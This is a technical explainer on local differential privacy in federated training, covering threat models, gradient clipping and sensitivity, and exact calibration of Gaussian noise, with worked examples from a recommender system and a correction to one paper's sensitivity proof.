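# Calibrating Gaussian noise and gradient clipping for per-step local differential privacy in federated training, and what post-processing allows afterwards

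## What does local differential privacy protect in federated training, and from whom?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, called clients, which may be a handful of hospitals or millions of phones. A central server coordinates the clients. Some of these systems also guarantee local differential privacy. Each client randomises what it uploads, so that whoever runs the server can infer only a limited amount about that client's data.

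In each round of training, the server sends the current model to the clients. Each client computes a gradient, a vector that gives the direction and rate at which the model's error on that client's data changes with each parameter. The clients upload their gradients, or the parameters they obtain by applying them, and the server averages the uploads into a new model for the next round. Kim, Günlü and Schaefer (2021) show in *Federated Learning with Local Differential Privacy* that if the server weights each gradient by the number of examples used to compute it, the average equals the gradient that one computer would obtain from the pooled examples.

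The raw data never leave the client, but the client uploads gradients computed from them, so the uploads contain information about the data. The survey *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes how attackers can use shared updates to test whether a particular record was in the training set, or to reconstruct parts of the records.

In a recommender system, an upload can show very directly which items a user saved. *Personalized and Multi-View Representation for Federated Cold-Start Recommendation* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats each user as a client. In its experiment on CiteULike, a site for saving scientific articles, a client uploads a table with one row of 64 numbers for each of 13,584 articles. A row changes only if its article was among the client's training examples, which mix the articles the user saved with five times as many random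 others. One unprotected upload therefore leaves some doubt about which articles the user saved. Comparing uploads across rounds removes that doubt, because the client draws new random articles each time but reuses the saved ones.

In this dataset, an average user has about 30 saved articles, so about 150 of the other 13,550 rows (1.1%) change by chance in a round. If the draws are uniform, the expected number of unsaved articles that change in three consecutive rounds is about 0.02, so three uploads without noise would reveal the user's reading list.

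### The definition

Differential privacy sets a limit on inferences of this kind. It applies to a procedure with random output, and it bounds how far the output probabilities may shift when the input changes. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two inputs x and x′ that the guarantee compares and every set H of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ H] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ H] + δ.

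The guarantee is local when x is the data of a single client and M(x) is everything that the client releases.

In a simple example, survey respondents answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 2/3 and falsely with probability 1/3, and only they know which they did. A person whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 2/3, and a person whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/3. The ratio is 2, so the survey satisfies the definition with e^ε = 2, or ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and δ = 0. An interviewer who thought yes and no equally likely beforehand can be at most two-thirds sure of the true answer after hearing the reply. The survey can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes. If 40% of the replies are "yes", the estimate is 3 × 0.40 − 1 = 20%.

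Larger values of ε give much weaker protection. Lim and colleagues test ε = 4, 8 and 10 for a single noised gradient. At ε = 4 the factor e^ε is about 55, so in the worst case a server operator who began with even odds between two possible reading histories could end up at about 55 to 1. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000.

The second number, δ, allows for outputs whose probability ratio exceeds e^ε. Suppose the respondent's die fails once in 100,000 interviews and the interviewer learns the true answer for certain. That outcome is possible under one truth and impossible under the other, so no finite ε can bound the ratio, but δ = 0.00001 allows for it. Gaussian noise also needs a nonzero δ, because the ratio between two bell curves with different centres grows without limit in the tails, so it exceeds e^ε at some rare outputs however large ε is.

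*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes δ as the probability of privacy leakage. That fits the broken die but overstates the risk for Gaussian noise, where most outputs in the tail shift the odds only somewhat further than e^ε. Fu and colleagues advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of records. Lim and colleagues set it from the number of users, as 1/|U|^1.1, or about 0.000076 for the 5,551 users of CiteULike.

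### Who adds the noise

Whether the server or the clients add the noise determines whom the clients must trust. *Differential Privacy*, a documentation page for the widely used federated learning framework Flower, describes both arrangements. In central differential privacy, the clients send updates clipped to a maximum length, and the server adds noise once, to the combined update. Anyone who later sees the model sees only the effect of the noised update, but the server has already received every client's update without noise. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before anything leaves the device, so the server never receives an update without noise.

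Local noise reduces accuracy because each client must add enough to hide itself alone, whereas one draw of central noise hides every client at once. If 5,551 clients each add as much noise as the server would have added once, the noise in the sum is √5,551, or about 75, times as large.

The local arrangement is older than the term differential privacy. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the survey technique above in 1965 to remedy what he called "evasive answer bias", and *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016) counts it among the oldest forms of privacy. In *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008), Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues turned it into a general model of learning, in which a learner sees each person's entry only through a "local randomiser". They allowed protocols with several rounds, where later questions depend on earlier replies, and proved that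 some learning problems need exponentially more data in the local model than with a trusted curator. Google, Apple and Microsoft later adopted local privacy for collecting usage statistics. Federated training is a many-round protocol of the same kind, in which the question is the current model and the reply is a gradient with thousands or millions of coordinates.

### The adversary

The usual adversary is an "honest but curious" server. It follows the protocol, but its operator keeps every message and tries to infer the clients' data from all of them together. *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) calls this the standard threat model for private federated learning. In *PAC-DP*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) specify that such a server sees which clients took part in each round, all their noised uploads, and the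 model it broadcasts. It does not see raw data, the gradients of single examples, or any value before clipping. Their guarantee does not hide which clients took part in which rounds.

Behnia, Birrell and colleagues (2025) prove in *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* that their bound on a client's privacy loss holds whatever models the server sends, as long as the server's only access to that client's data is through the client's earlier uploads. The client clips and adds noise on its own device, which limits what it releases for any model it receives, including one designed to extract information.

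A dishonest server can still plant a backdoor in the model by leaving out some updates or injecting false ones, and local noise does not prevent this. Behnia and colleagues add a separate cryptographic check for that purpose. The privacy guarantee also covers eavesdroppers and other clients, because they see no more than the server does. It does not cover the client's own device, where malicious software could read the data before the noise is added.

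### One name for two promises

Papers on federated training use "local differential privacy" for two guarantees that differ greatly in strength. Both require the same inequality to hold, but for different sets of pairs x and x′.

Under a **client-level guarantee**, x and x′ are any two datasets the client might hold. For a phone user, this means that replacing the phone's entire history with a stranger's would change the probability of each possible upload by no more than the definition allows. Lim and colleagues use this version, with the words "any two inputs". So do Fu and colleagues, who remark that neighbouring datasets do not exist in local differential privacy. This reading follows from the 2008 model, where a local randomiser takes a database with one entry, so any two inputs differ in one entry and are therefore neighbours.

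Under a **record-level guarantee**, x and x′ are two versions of one client's dataset that differ in a single record. If the client is a hospital, its upload would look almost the same with or without any one patient's record. The upload may still reveal facts about the hospital as a whole, such as an unusual number of diabetic patients. Zhou and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Behnia and colleagues all define their guarantee this way and call it local.

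Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, object to calling the record-level guarantee local differential privacy. In their terms, local differential privacy assumes that people trust nobody, so each patient would have to scramble a test result before showing it to their own doctor. Patients usually trust their hospital, so this stricter guarantee would reduce accuracy without benefiting them. Lowy and Razaviyayn call the record-level guarantee "inter-silo record-level differential privacy", where a silo is an organisation that holds many people's data. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024) notes that the two guarantees are the same if every client holds exactly one record.

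A client-level guarantee implies a record-level one with the same ε and δ, because it covers any two datasets, including two that differ in one record. Converting in the other direction weakens the guarantee. If a procedure satisfies (ε, δ) for one record, the standard conversion gives kε and k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ for k records. For a user with 30 saved articles, a record-level ε of 0.1 becomes 3, and δ grows about 545-fold.

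In *ULDP-FL*, Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023) calculated ε for a typical long training run. It rose from 2.85 for one record to 2,100 for 32 records and 11,400 for 64. These are upper bounds, and the true loss may be smaller, but an ε of 2,100 gives a phone user no meaningful guarantee about their history as a whole.

Local differential privacy usually means a client-level guarantee when each client is one person with a phone, and a record-level guarantee when each client is a hospital, bank or school. Because the term is used for both, the definition is needed to tell which one applies. "Any two inputs" indicates the client level, while "adjacent" or "neighbouring" datasets indicate the record level.

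The term "client-level" can also be misleading, since many papers use it when the server adds the noise. *Fed-IGTD* (2026), for example, adds noise to the sum of the institutions' updates to hide whether an institution took part in training.

| Guarantee | Who adds noise | Inputs the guarantee compares | Whom a person must trust | Usual clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central, client-level | Server | All clients' data, with and without one client | The server and the other clients | Phones |
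| Local, client-level | Each client | Any two datasets of one client | Only their own device | Phones |
| Local, record-level | Each client | One client's data with one record changed | The organisation that holds their record | Hospitals, banks |

Neither local version fully covers a patient treated at two hospitals. Each hospital limits what its own uploads reveal about its own record of the patient, but an observer can combine the uploads from both. Kato and colleagues built their method for this case, and it protects all of one person's records, across all organisations, as a single unit.

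### The recipe and its notation

The basic client-side procedure has five lines. Q is the set of parameters the client shares, L is the error on the client's own data, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

```
1. compute    G ← gradient of L with respect to Q
2. clip       Ḡ ← G · min(1, C / ‖G‖)
3. add noise  G̃ ← Ḡ + Z,  each coordinate of Z drawn from N(0, s²)
4. update     Q ← Q − η · G̃
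5. upload     Q
```

Line 2 shortens any gradient longer than C to length C. The noise added in line 3 is the only source of privacy, and the client uses the bound C to work out how much noise is enough. In Lim and colleagues' system, Q is the table of article rows, with 13,584 × 64 = 869,376 coordinates. Every coordinate receives noise, including those in the rows of articles that were not in the batch. The parameters that describe the user stay on the device.

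The listing clips the whole gradient once, which suits a client-level guarantee. For a record-level guarantee, Zhou and colleagues clip each record's gradient separately and average the results before adding noise, so that a single record has less influence on the upload.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| C | Clipping norm | The maximum length of a gradient after clipping |
| Δ | Sensitivity | The largest distance by which the released vector, before noise, can move between two inputs that the guarantee compares |
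| s | Noise standard deviation | The standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate |
| σ | Noise multiplier | The ratio s/C |
| μ | Privacy ratio | The ratio Δ/s, which alone fixes the privacy of a Gaussian release |

Some papers define the multiplier as s/Δ instead, Zhou and colleagues among them, so the same σ can stand for different amounts of noise.

A step is one gradient computation on a client (lines 1 to 4), a round is one exchange with the server, and a run is the whole training. The average CiteULike user has about 180 examples, which fit into one batch of 256, so a round is a single step for that user. Every client takes part in all 300 rounds of the run. Lim and colleagues report a per-step ε, which covers one noised gradient, whereas the total guarantee covers everything a client releases during the run.

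Under composition, the privacy losses of several releases from the same data add up, so the total guarantee is weaker than the per-step one. Post-processing is any computation on a private output that does not read the private data again, and it cannot weaken the guarantee. The models that the server broadcasts are therefore private too, as Lowy and Razaviyayn note.

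## How does clipping limit what one step can reveal?

Noise can hide a change in the data only if the change doesn't move the gradient much further than the scale of the noise. Suppose a model has one parameter and the client adds noise with standard deviation 1. If one possible reading history gives a gradient of 0 and another gives 1,000, the server operator can tell from an upload of 1,000.7 which history is real. Noise with standard deviation 10,000 would hide that difference, but another pair of histories might give gradients a million apart. The guarantee covers every pair, so the client needs an upper limit on the distance between gradients before it can choose the noise.

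Neural networks have no such built-in limit. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (Ranaweera, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives as the reason for clipping that nobody knows in advance how large the gradients of a deep network can be. In the recommender of Lim and colleagues, an example's gradient for its article's row is the prediction error times the slope of the score with respect to that row. With the usual sigmoid output, the error is at most 1, but the slope depends on the weights of the user's private scoring network, which have no fixed maximum. The largest gradient in the client's own data cannot serve as the limit, because other datasets could produce larger ones.

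### The clipping formula

Clipping, the second line of the client's procedure, imposes the missing limit. It multiplies the gradient g by a factor that is never more than 1:

ḡ = g · min(1, C/‖g‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Take g = (3, 4) and C = 1. The length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the factor is 1/5 and the clipped gradient is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and points the same way. The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so C/‖g‖ is 2, the factor is 1 and nothing changes. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) writes the formula as g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), which gives the same result.

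Clipping discards some information. With a clipping norm of 1, the gradients (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.6, 0.8). But clipping alone does not make the upload private, because (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6), which is still easy to distinguish from the other two.

### Any two inputs: 2C

Under a client-level guarantee, g and g′ are gradients from any two datasets the client might hold. After clipping, each has length at most C. The triangle inequality states that the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance by way of a third. With the origin as the third point,

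‖ḡ − ḡ′‖ ≤ ‖ḡ‖ + ‖ḡ′‖ ≤ C + C = 2C.

Lim and colleagues prove their sensitivity bound of 2C this way. The bound can't be smaller, because with C = 1, clipping turns the gradients (3, 4) and (−3, −4) into (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), which are exactly 2 apart. The same bound holds for a gradient with 869,376 coordinates, because clipped gradients fill a ball of radius C, whose diameter is 2C in any dimension.

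Lim and colleagues call C the "clipping threshold (sensitivity)" when describing their experiments, but their proof uses 2C as the sensitivity. Code that uses C instead would add half the noise that the proof requires.

### One record: what per-example clipping changes

Clipping the gradient of the whole batch gives a sensitivity of 2C, even if a hospital wants only a record-level guarantee, which hides one patient's record at a time. Suppose that C = 1, the model has one parameter, and the gradients in the batch sum to 5, which clipping reduces to 1. Adding one record with a gradient of −100 changes the sum to −95, which clips to −1, so one record moves the result by 2C. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) gives the same bound for clipping an aggregate of unbounded gradients.

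To limit the effect of any one record, the client computes separate gradients g₁, …, g_B for its B examples, clips each to length at most C, and then sums them. Adding or removing one record adds or removes one term, so the sum changes by at most C. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) derives the sensitivity of the standard algorithm for private training in this way. Replacing one record with another removes one term and adds a different one, so the sum can change by up to 2C.

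Many clients release the mean instead. If the batch always holds B records and one of them is replaced by another, B − 1 terms stay the same and

‖mean − mean′‖ = ‖ḡᵢ − ḡᵢ′‖ / B ≤ 2C/B.

This step assumes that the client computes both sets of gradients at the same model. A client that carries private momentum or other private state between steps can violate that assumption, and the bound then fails.

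If the client divides by the actual number of records, adding one record to a batch of B − 1 moves the mean by ‖ḡ − m‖/B, where ḡ is the new clipped gradient and m is the old mean. Both have length at most C, so the bound is again 2C/B. The bound is C/B if the divisor is a constant that does not depend on the data, or under zero-out adjacency, which keeps the batch size fixed and compares a record with a blank one whose gradient is zero.

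### Why averaging first gains nothing

Clipping the mean gradient to length C after averaging leaves a sensitivity of 2C for every batch size B. Each record's gradient counts for only 1/B of the mean, but if its length has no limit, it can still move the mean any distance. With B = 1,000, a gradient of −5,000,000 shifts the mean by −5,000, enough to move it from one side of the clipping ball to the other. Clipping each record's gradient to length C before averaging limits its contribution to the mean to C/B.

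*EasyPPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning rather than privacy, gives a formula that covers both clipping before averaging and clipping after. It splits B gradients into groups of m, averages each group, clips each group's average to length c, and averages the results. Replacing one gradient changes only one of the B/m groups, so the final average moves by at most 2cm/B. Setting m = 1 gives per-example clipping, with a bound of 2c/B, and setting m = B gives whole-batch clipping, with a bound of 2c that doesn't shrink as the batch grows.

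For a batch of 256 records and a record-level guarantee, per-example clipping with the same C needs 256 times less noise on the mean. The gain is the same whether the client adds noise to the mean or to the sum, because dividing the noisy sum by the batch size B divides both the sensitivity and the noise by B, leaving the privacy ratio μ unchanged. A larger batch improves the signal-to-noise ratio because the sum includes more records' contributions while its noise stays the same size.

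Under a client-level guarantee this advantage disappears, because all B records may change at once. The mean of B clipped gradients can then move from one vector of length C to its opposite, a distance of 2C. Lim and colleagues would therefore not reduce the sensitivity by clipping each article's gradient separately.

Per-example clipping can also change the direction of the update. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* gives an example with gradients of 4, −1 and −1 and C = 1. Their mean is 2/3, but after clipping they become 1, −1 and −1, with a mean of −1/3, so the model moves the wrong way. Whole-batch clipping can shorten the gradient but never changes its direction. *DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports that both methods can reach similar accuracy, but that whole-batch clipping needs more communication rounds and per-example clipping needs a larger C.

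### Layers clipped separately

Gradients in different layers of a network can differ greatly in length, so some clients clip each layer l to its own norm C_l. Because the layers occupy different coordinates, their distances combine by Pythagoras' theorem. For a sum of per-example gradients with one record added or removed, *SMA-DP* (2026) proves that each group of parameters moves by at most its own clipping norm. The whole vector therefore moves by at most

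Δ = √(C₁² + C₂² + … + C_L²).

If each layer l is clipped separately to a norm C_l, the overall sensitivity is the square root of the sum of the squared C_l. Two layers with clipping norms of 3 and 4 give a sensitivity of 5, and ten layers with a norm of 1 each give √10, or about 3.2. If the guarantee covers any two inputs, or the replacement of one record, each layer's clipped gradient can change by up to 2C_l, so the overall sensitivity doubles. To keep the sensitivity that a single clipping norm C would give, a client whose model has L layers can set every C_l to C/√L.

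### Clipping the change after several local steps

A client may train for many steps between exchanges with the server and add noise only once, before uploading. It starts from the parameters Q₀ that the server sent and trains for K steps without noise to reach Q_K. It then clips the total change Q_K − Q₀ to length at most C and adds noise to the result. Any two clipped changes are at most 2C apart, regardless of the number of steps, the batch size or the optimiser.

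Clipping the gradients inside the K steps does not give a comparable record-level bound. Suppose that the client clips each example's gradient, uses batches of B, and multiplies by the learning rate η. Replacing one record changes the parameters by at most 2ηC/B in the first step. From the second step on, the two versions of the client are training different models, so every example's gradient can differ, and each later step can add up to 2ηC. The worst case after K steps is

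2ηC/B + 2ηC(K − 1).

With B = 100 and K = 10 this is about 18ηC, compared with 0.2ηC if the replaced record did not affect the other records' gradients. *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (2024) separates the two causes across rounds. It defines "data sensitivity" as the effect of training on different data from the same starting model, and "model sensitivity" as the effect of training on the same data from different starting models. The same split applies to the steps within a round. Proving a bound smaller than the worst case requires assumptions about how smoothly the gradient varies with the model, which are hard to verify for a neural network.

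The client clips its change to the model rather than the model itself, and *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (2021) compares the two approaches. A model's parameter vector usually has a much larger norm than one round's change to it, so clipping the model needs a larger C and more noise. The paper also proves that for any fixed C there is a simple convex problem on which training with clipped models never reaches the best solution. Training with clipped changes can reach it on linear regression problems, given suitable learning rates and numbers of local steps.

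### The sensitivities side by side

| What the client clips | What it adds noise to | Inputs the guarantee compares | Sensitivity Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gradient | The clipped gradient | Any two datasets | 2C |
| Each example's gradient | The sum | With and without one record | C |
| Each example's gradient | The sum | One record or another in its place | 2C |
| Each example's gradient | The mean over a fixed batch B | One record or another in its place | 2C/B |
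| Each example's gradient | The mean over a fixed batch B | One record or a blank with zero gradient | C/B |
| Each example's gradient | The mean over a fixed batch B | Any two datasets | 2C |
| Each example's gradient, layer by layer | The sum | With and without one record | √(ΣC_l²) |
| Whole model change after K steps | The clipped change | Any two datasets | 2C |

### A factor of two in published proofs

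Two recent papers on federated training derive different sensitivities for the mean of clipped gradients when one record replaces another. In *DP-FedSOFIM*, Nair, Sen and colleagues (2026) define neighbouring datasets as equal in size and differing in one record. Each client uses its whole dataset D in every round, so the batch size is |D|. They find that the sum of clipped gradients changes by at most 2C and the mean by at most 2C/|D|, as in the table.

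Zhou and colleagues, in the paper on PAC-DP, define neighbouring batches as those that "differ in exactly one record", which could mean addition, removal or replacement. Their proof considers "replacing one record" and bounds the change in the mean clipped gradient by C/B. This bound is wrong, as a batch of two shows. Suppose C = 1 and the clipped gradients are 1 and 0, so their mean is 0.5. Replacing the first record with one whose gradient is −1 changes the mean to −0.5. The change is 1, or 2C/B, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.5.

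The noise in PAC-DP has standard deviation zC/B, where z is the noise multiplier for an assumed sensitivity of C/B. The true sensitivity is 2C/B, so the actual multiplier is z/2. For a single round, Zhou and colleagues compute ε = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/z, so the correct ε is twice the one they claim. With z = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the claimed ε is 0.48 and the correct ε is 0.97.

The calculation for the whole run uses the same sensitivity, and because the loss per round depends on the square of 1/z, that loss comes out four times too small. After 50 rounds with the same z and δ, this calculation gives a total ε of 3.6, while the correct sensitivity gives 7.8. The proof therefore supports a guarantee about half as strong as the one stated. Since ε is an upper bound on the privacy loss, the error does not show that PAC-DP leaks any particular record.

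The error probably comes from combining two conventions. *Dual-Priv Pruning* (2025) describes C/B, where B is the batch size, as the figure researchers commonly use for the mean when they add or remove a record, but that figure does not carry over to replacing one. *InvisibleInk* (2025), a paper on private text generation, acknowledges a similar mismatch in its experiments, which "(incorrectly)" use the C/B bound for zero-out adjacency although their chosen comparison requires 2C/B.

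PAC-DP can be corrected either by doubling the noise, which makes the stated ε valid for replacement, or by keeping the noise and comparing a record only with a blank one (zero-out). *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) shows that a release with privacy ratio μ under replacement has ratio μ/2 under zero-out. Equal ε values from PAC-DP and DP-FedSOFIM therefore do not represent the same protection until one of them has been converted.

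## How much Gaussian noise does one step need?

Once a client knows the sensitivity Δ, it can calculate the noise. Most papers use a theorem known as the classical Gaussian mechanism. If ε and δ both lie between 0 and 1, then adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation

s = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

to every coordinate satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Suppose the client clips its whole gradient to length 1, so that Δ = 2, and wants ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. The square root is 4.84, so s = 2 × 4.84 / 0.5 ≈ 19.4.

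The noise is proportional to Δ and inversely proportional to ε. It depends only weakly on δ. In this example, making δ one thousand times smaller increases the noise by 26%.

### The condition that many papers omit

The theorem's proof covers only ε below 1, and many real systems use larger values. *Mind the Gap* (Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann, 2026) lists ε = 4 for Apple's emoji suggestions, 14.4 for LinkedIn's labour market statistics and 19.61 for the redistricting data of the 2020 US Census. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) says this limit is "often overlooked in the literature", which leads to incorrect privacy claims.

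*Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists twelve papers from 2014 to 2018 that used the classical formula, or an older version with 2 in place of 1.25, at values of ε between 6 and about 32. In each paper the noise was too small for the stated guarantee. At ε = 10 and δ = 0.01, for example, the classical formula gives a standard deviation of 0.311Δ, but the guarantee requires at least 0.350Δ.

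The formula does not fail as soon as ε passes 1. Zhao and colleagues calculated the point at which it does:

| δ | The classical formula fails above ε = |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 7.47 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 8.00 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 8.43 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 8.79 |

Between 1 and these values the formula happens to give enough noise, although its proof does not show this.

### The privacy loss variable

The reason for the failure, and the exact amount of noise, both follow from a quantity called the privacy loss. Let p be the probability density of the outputs when the input is x, and p′ the density when the input is x′. The privacy loss of an output y is

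L(y) = ln( p(y) / p′(y) ).

If L(y) = 2, the output is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely under x as under x′. A negative loss means the output is more likely under x′. Because the output is random, the loss is also random and has a distribution.

For Gaussian noise the distribution is simple. Let f(x) be the clipped gradient, Z the noise, v = f(x) − f(x′) the difference between the two possible gradients, and D the length of v. The density of an output y under x is proportional to exp(−‖y − f(x)‖²/2s²), so

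L(y) = ( ‖y − f(x′)‖² − ‖y − f(x)‖² ) / 2s².

When x is the true input, y = f(x) + Z. Then y − f(x) = Z and y − f(x′) = Z + v, and expanding the squares gives

L = D²/2s² + (Z · v)/s².

The product Z · v is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s²D². The privacy loss is therefore Gaussian with mean D²/(2s²) and variance D²/s². For the two inputs that are farthest apart, D = Δ, so the mean is Δ²/(2s²) and the variance is Δ²/s².

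The privacy loss has mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ, where μ = Δ/s is the privacy ratio. When μ = 1, the mean loss is 0.5, and the loss exceeds 4 only if the noise is more than 3.5 standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in 4,300 releases.

Only the part of the noise that points along v affects the privacy loss, so the same s protects a gradient with one coordinate and a gradient with 869,376 coordinates if Δ is the same.

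### Why the classical formula breaks

The classical proof shows that the loss reaches ε with probability at most δ, which is sufficient for (ε, δ)-privacy. The loss is L = μ²/2 + μW, where W is a standard Gaussian variable, so it reaches ε when W is at least ε/μ − μ/2.

The classical formula sets ε/μ to k = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)). The probability that W exceeds k is well below δ, but the privacy loss exceeds ε whenever W exceeds the lower threshold k − μ/2. The gap, μ/2 = ε/(2k), grows with ε. For small ε, lowering the threshold by this much multiplies the probability by about e^(ε/2). At ε = 1 that factor is about 1.65, and the probability stays below δ. At ε = 8 and δ = 0.000076, the factor is about 44, and the probability is about three times δ.

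The formula still gives a valid guarantee at that point because the sufficient condition is stricter than the definition of differential privacy.

### The exact condition

Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, replaced the sufficient condition with an exact one. The definition requires that, for every set H of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ H] − e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ H] ≤ δ.

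An output raises the left side only if it is more than e^ε times as likely under x as under x′. The worst H is therefore the set of outputs whose privacy loss is at least ε, and checking that set is enough.

For Gaussian noise this reduces to a problem on a line. Measure positions along v in units of s, with the centre for x′ at 0 and the centre for x at μ. The loss at position t is μt − μ²/2, which is at least ε when t is at least ε/μ + μ/2. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most t. Under x, the output lands in this region with probability Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ). Under x′, it does so with probability Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ). Putting both into the definition, with μ = Δ/s, gives

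Φ(Δ/2s − εs/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2s − εs/Δ) ≤ δ.

Balle and Wang also proved that the left side of the inequality increases with the distance between the two gradients, so a pair at distance Δ is the worst case. For any ε ≥ 0, a Gaussian release is (ε, δ)-private if and only if the inequality holds, so the smallest s that satisfies it is the smallest that guarantees (ε, δ)-privacy.

The classical proof counts every output with a loss above ε as a failure. The exact condition subtracts the probability that the factor e^ε already permits, which accounts for much of the difference in noise. The rest comes from the classical proof's approximation of the Gaussian tail. In Balle and Wang's experiments, exact calibration reduced the noise variance by a factor of 1.4 or more for ε close to 1, and by several orders of magnitude as ε approached 0. In that limit, the classical standard deviation grows without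 bound, but the exact one levels off, and for δ = 0.000076 it never exceeds about 5,200Δ.

### One number fixes the whole curve

Δ and s appear in the exact condition only as the ratio μ = Δ/s. Doubling both the clipping norm and the noise leaves the guarantee unchanged. For a given μ, the left side of the inequality is the smallest δ that is valid at each ε. With μ = 1, it gives:

| ε | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
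|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest valid δ | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.021 | 0.000047 |

All four pairs describe the same release. A statement that it is "(4, 0.000047)-private" picks out one point on the curve.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) uses μ to define privacy. A procedure is μ-GDP if its outputs on any two compared inputs are at least as hard to tell apart as two Gaussian variables with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart. *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the equivalent condition that the procedure must satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for every pair on the curve for μ. Some recent work sets the noise without using ε. For example, *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (2026) sets s = Δ/μ for a target μ, which needs no search or logarithm.

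The ratio μ also determines how well an observer can guess the input. If the observer initially considers the two inputs that are farthest apart equally likely, the best strategy is to pick the one whose centre is nearer to the noisy output. This guess is right with probability Φ(μ/2), which is 69% when μ = 1.

A single (ε, δ) pair determines μ only if the noise is known to be Gaussian. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, for every ε and every positive δ, some procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy but is not μ-GDP for any finite μ. One example is the survey whose die fails once in 100,000 interviews, because it occasionally reveals the true answer with certainty, which Gaussian noise never does.

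### Solving for the noise

The exact condition has no closed-form solution for s, but its left side decreases as s grows, so binary search can find the smallest s that satisfies it. The search starts with one value that is too small and one that is large enough, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the answer.

Take Δ = 2C, ε = 10 and δ = 0.000076, and search over the noise multiplier σ = s/C. At σ = 0.88 the left side is 0.00021, which is too high, and at σ = 1.10 it is well below δ. The first three midpoints are:

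| σ tried | Left side of the condition | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 0.000013 | Try less noise |
| 0.935 | 0.000054 | Try less noise |
| 0.9075 | 0.000108 | Try more noise |

The answer now lies between 0.9075 and 0.935, and halving this interval repeatedly converges on 0.9216. About 40 halvings reach the accuracy of 10⁻¹² that Balle and Wang used. Their published algorithm searches over a rescaled version of s and treats two cases separately to avoid rounding errors near the point where Δ/2s − εs/Δ changes sign.

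Zhao and colleagues offer a closed formula for devices that cannot run a search. For any ε and any δ below 0.5, it is enough to use

s = Δ · (c + √(c² + ε)) / (ε√2), where c = √( ln( 2 / (√(16δ + 1) − 1) ) ).

In the example above it gives σ = 1.004, about 9% more than the minimum.

### The floor under the noise

A large ε reduces the noise less than the classical formula implies. When s = Δ/√(2ε), the average privacy loss Δ²/2s² is exactly ε, so half of all outputs have a loss of ε or more. The smallest valid δ is then huge: 0.41 at ε = 10. Any useful δ therefore requires

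s > Δ/√(2ε).

Zhao and colleagues prove this floor for every ε of at least 0.01 and every δ up to 0.05. They also prove that the minimum noise approaches the floor as ε grows with δ held fixed. At large ε, the minimum noise therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√ε, so quadrupling ε only halves it. Any formula proportional to 1/ε, like the classical one, falls below the floor once ε is large enough, whatever constant replaces 1.25.

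Balle and Wang first proved this lower bound on s, but their theorem states it for too wide a range of δ. The error comes from an exponential factor in the proof that should cancel. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.4, their theorem requires s to be at least 0.71Δ, yet s = 0.59Δ satisfies their exact condition. The error doesn't matter in practice, because a δ of 0.4 is too large for an acceptable privacy guarantee.

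### A worked example: the recommender

Lim and colleagues' recommender has 5,551 CiteULike users and trains for 300 rounds. Its sensitivity is 2C, its per-step ε is 4, 8 or 10, and its δ is 5551^(−1.1) ≈ 0.0000761.

Lim and colleagues set the noise with the classical formula. Their appendix states it for any δ between 0 and 1 and does not mention a limit on ε, although all three of their values exceed 1. With Δ = 2C the formula becomes

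σ = s/C = (2/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

Here 1.25/δ ≈ 16,430, so √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) ≈ 4.406 and σ = 2 × 4.406/ε ≈ 8.81/ε. This gives σ = 2.20, 1.10 and 0.88 for ε = 4, 8 and 10. The clipping norm C cancels out, so the five values that Lim and colleagues tried, from 0.00001 to 1, all give the same per-step guarantee at a given σ.

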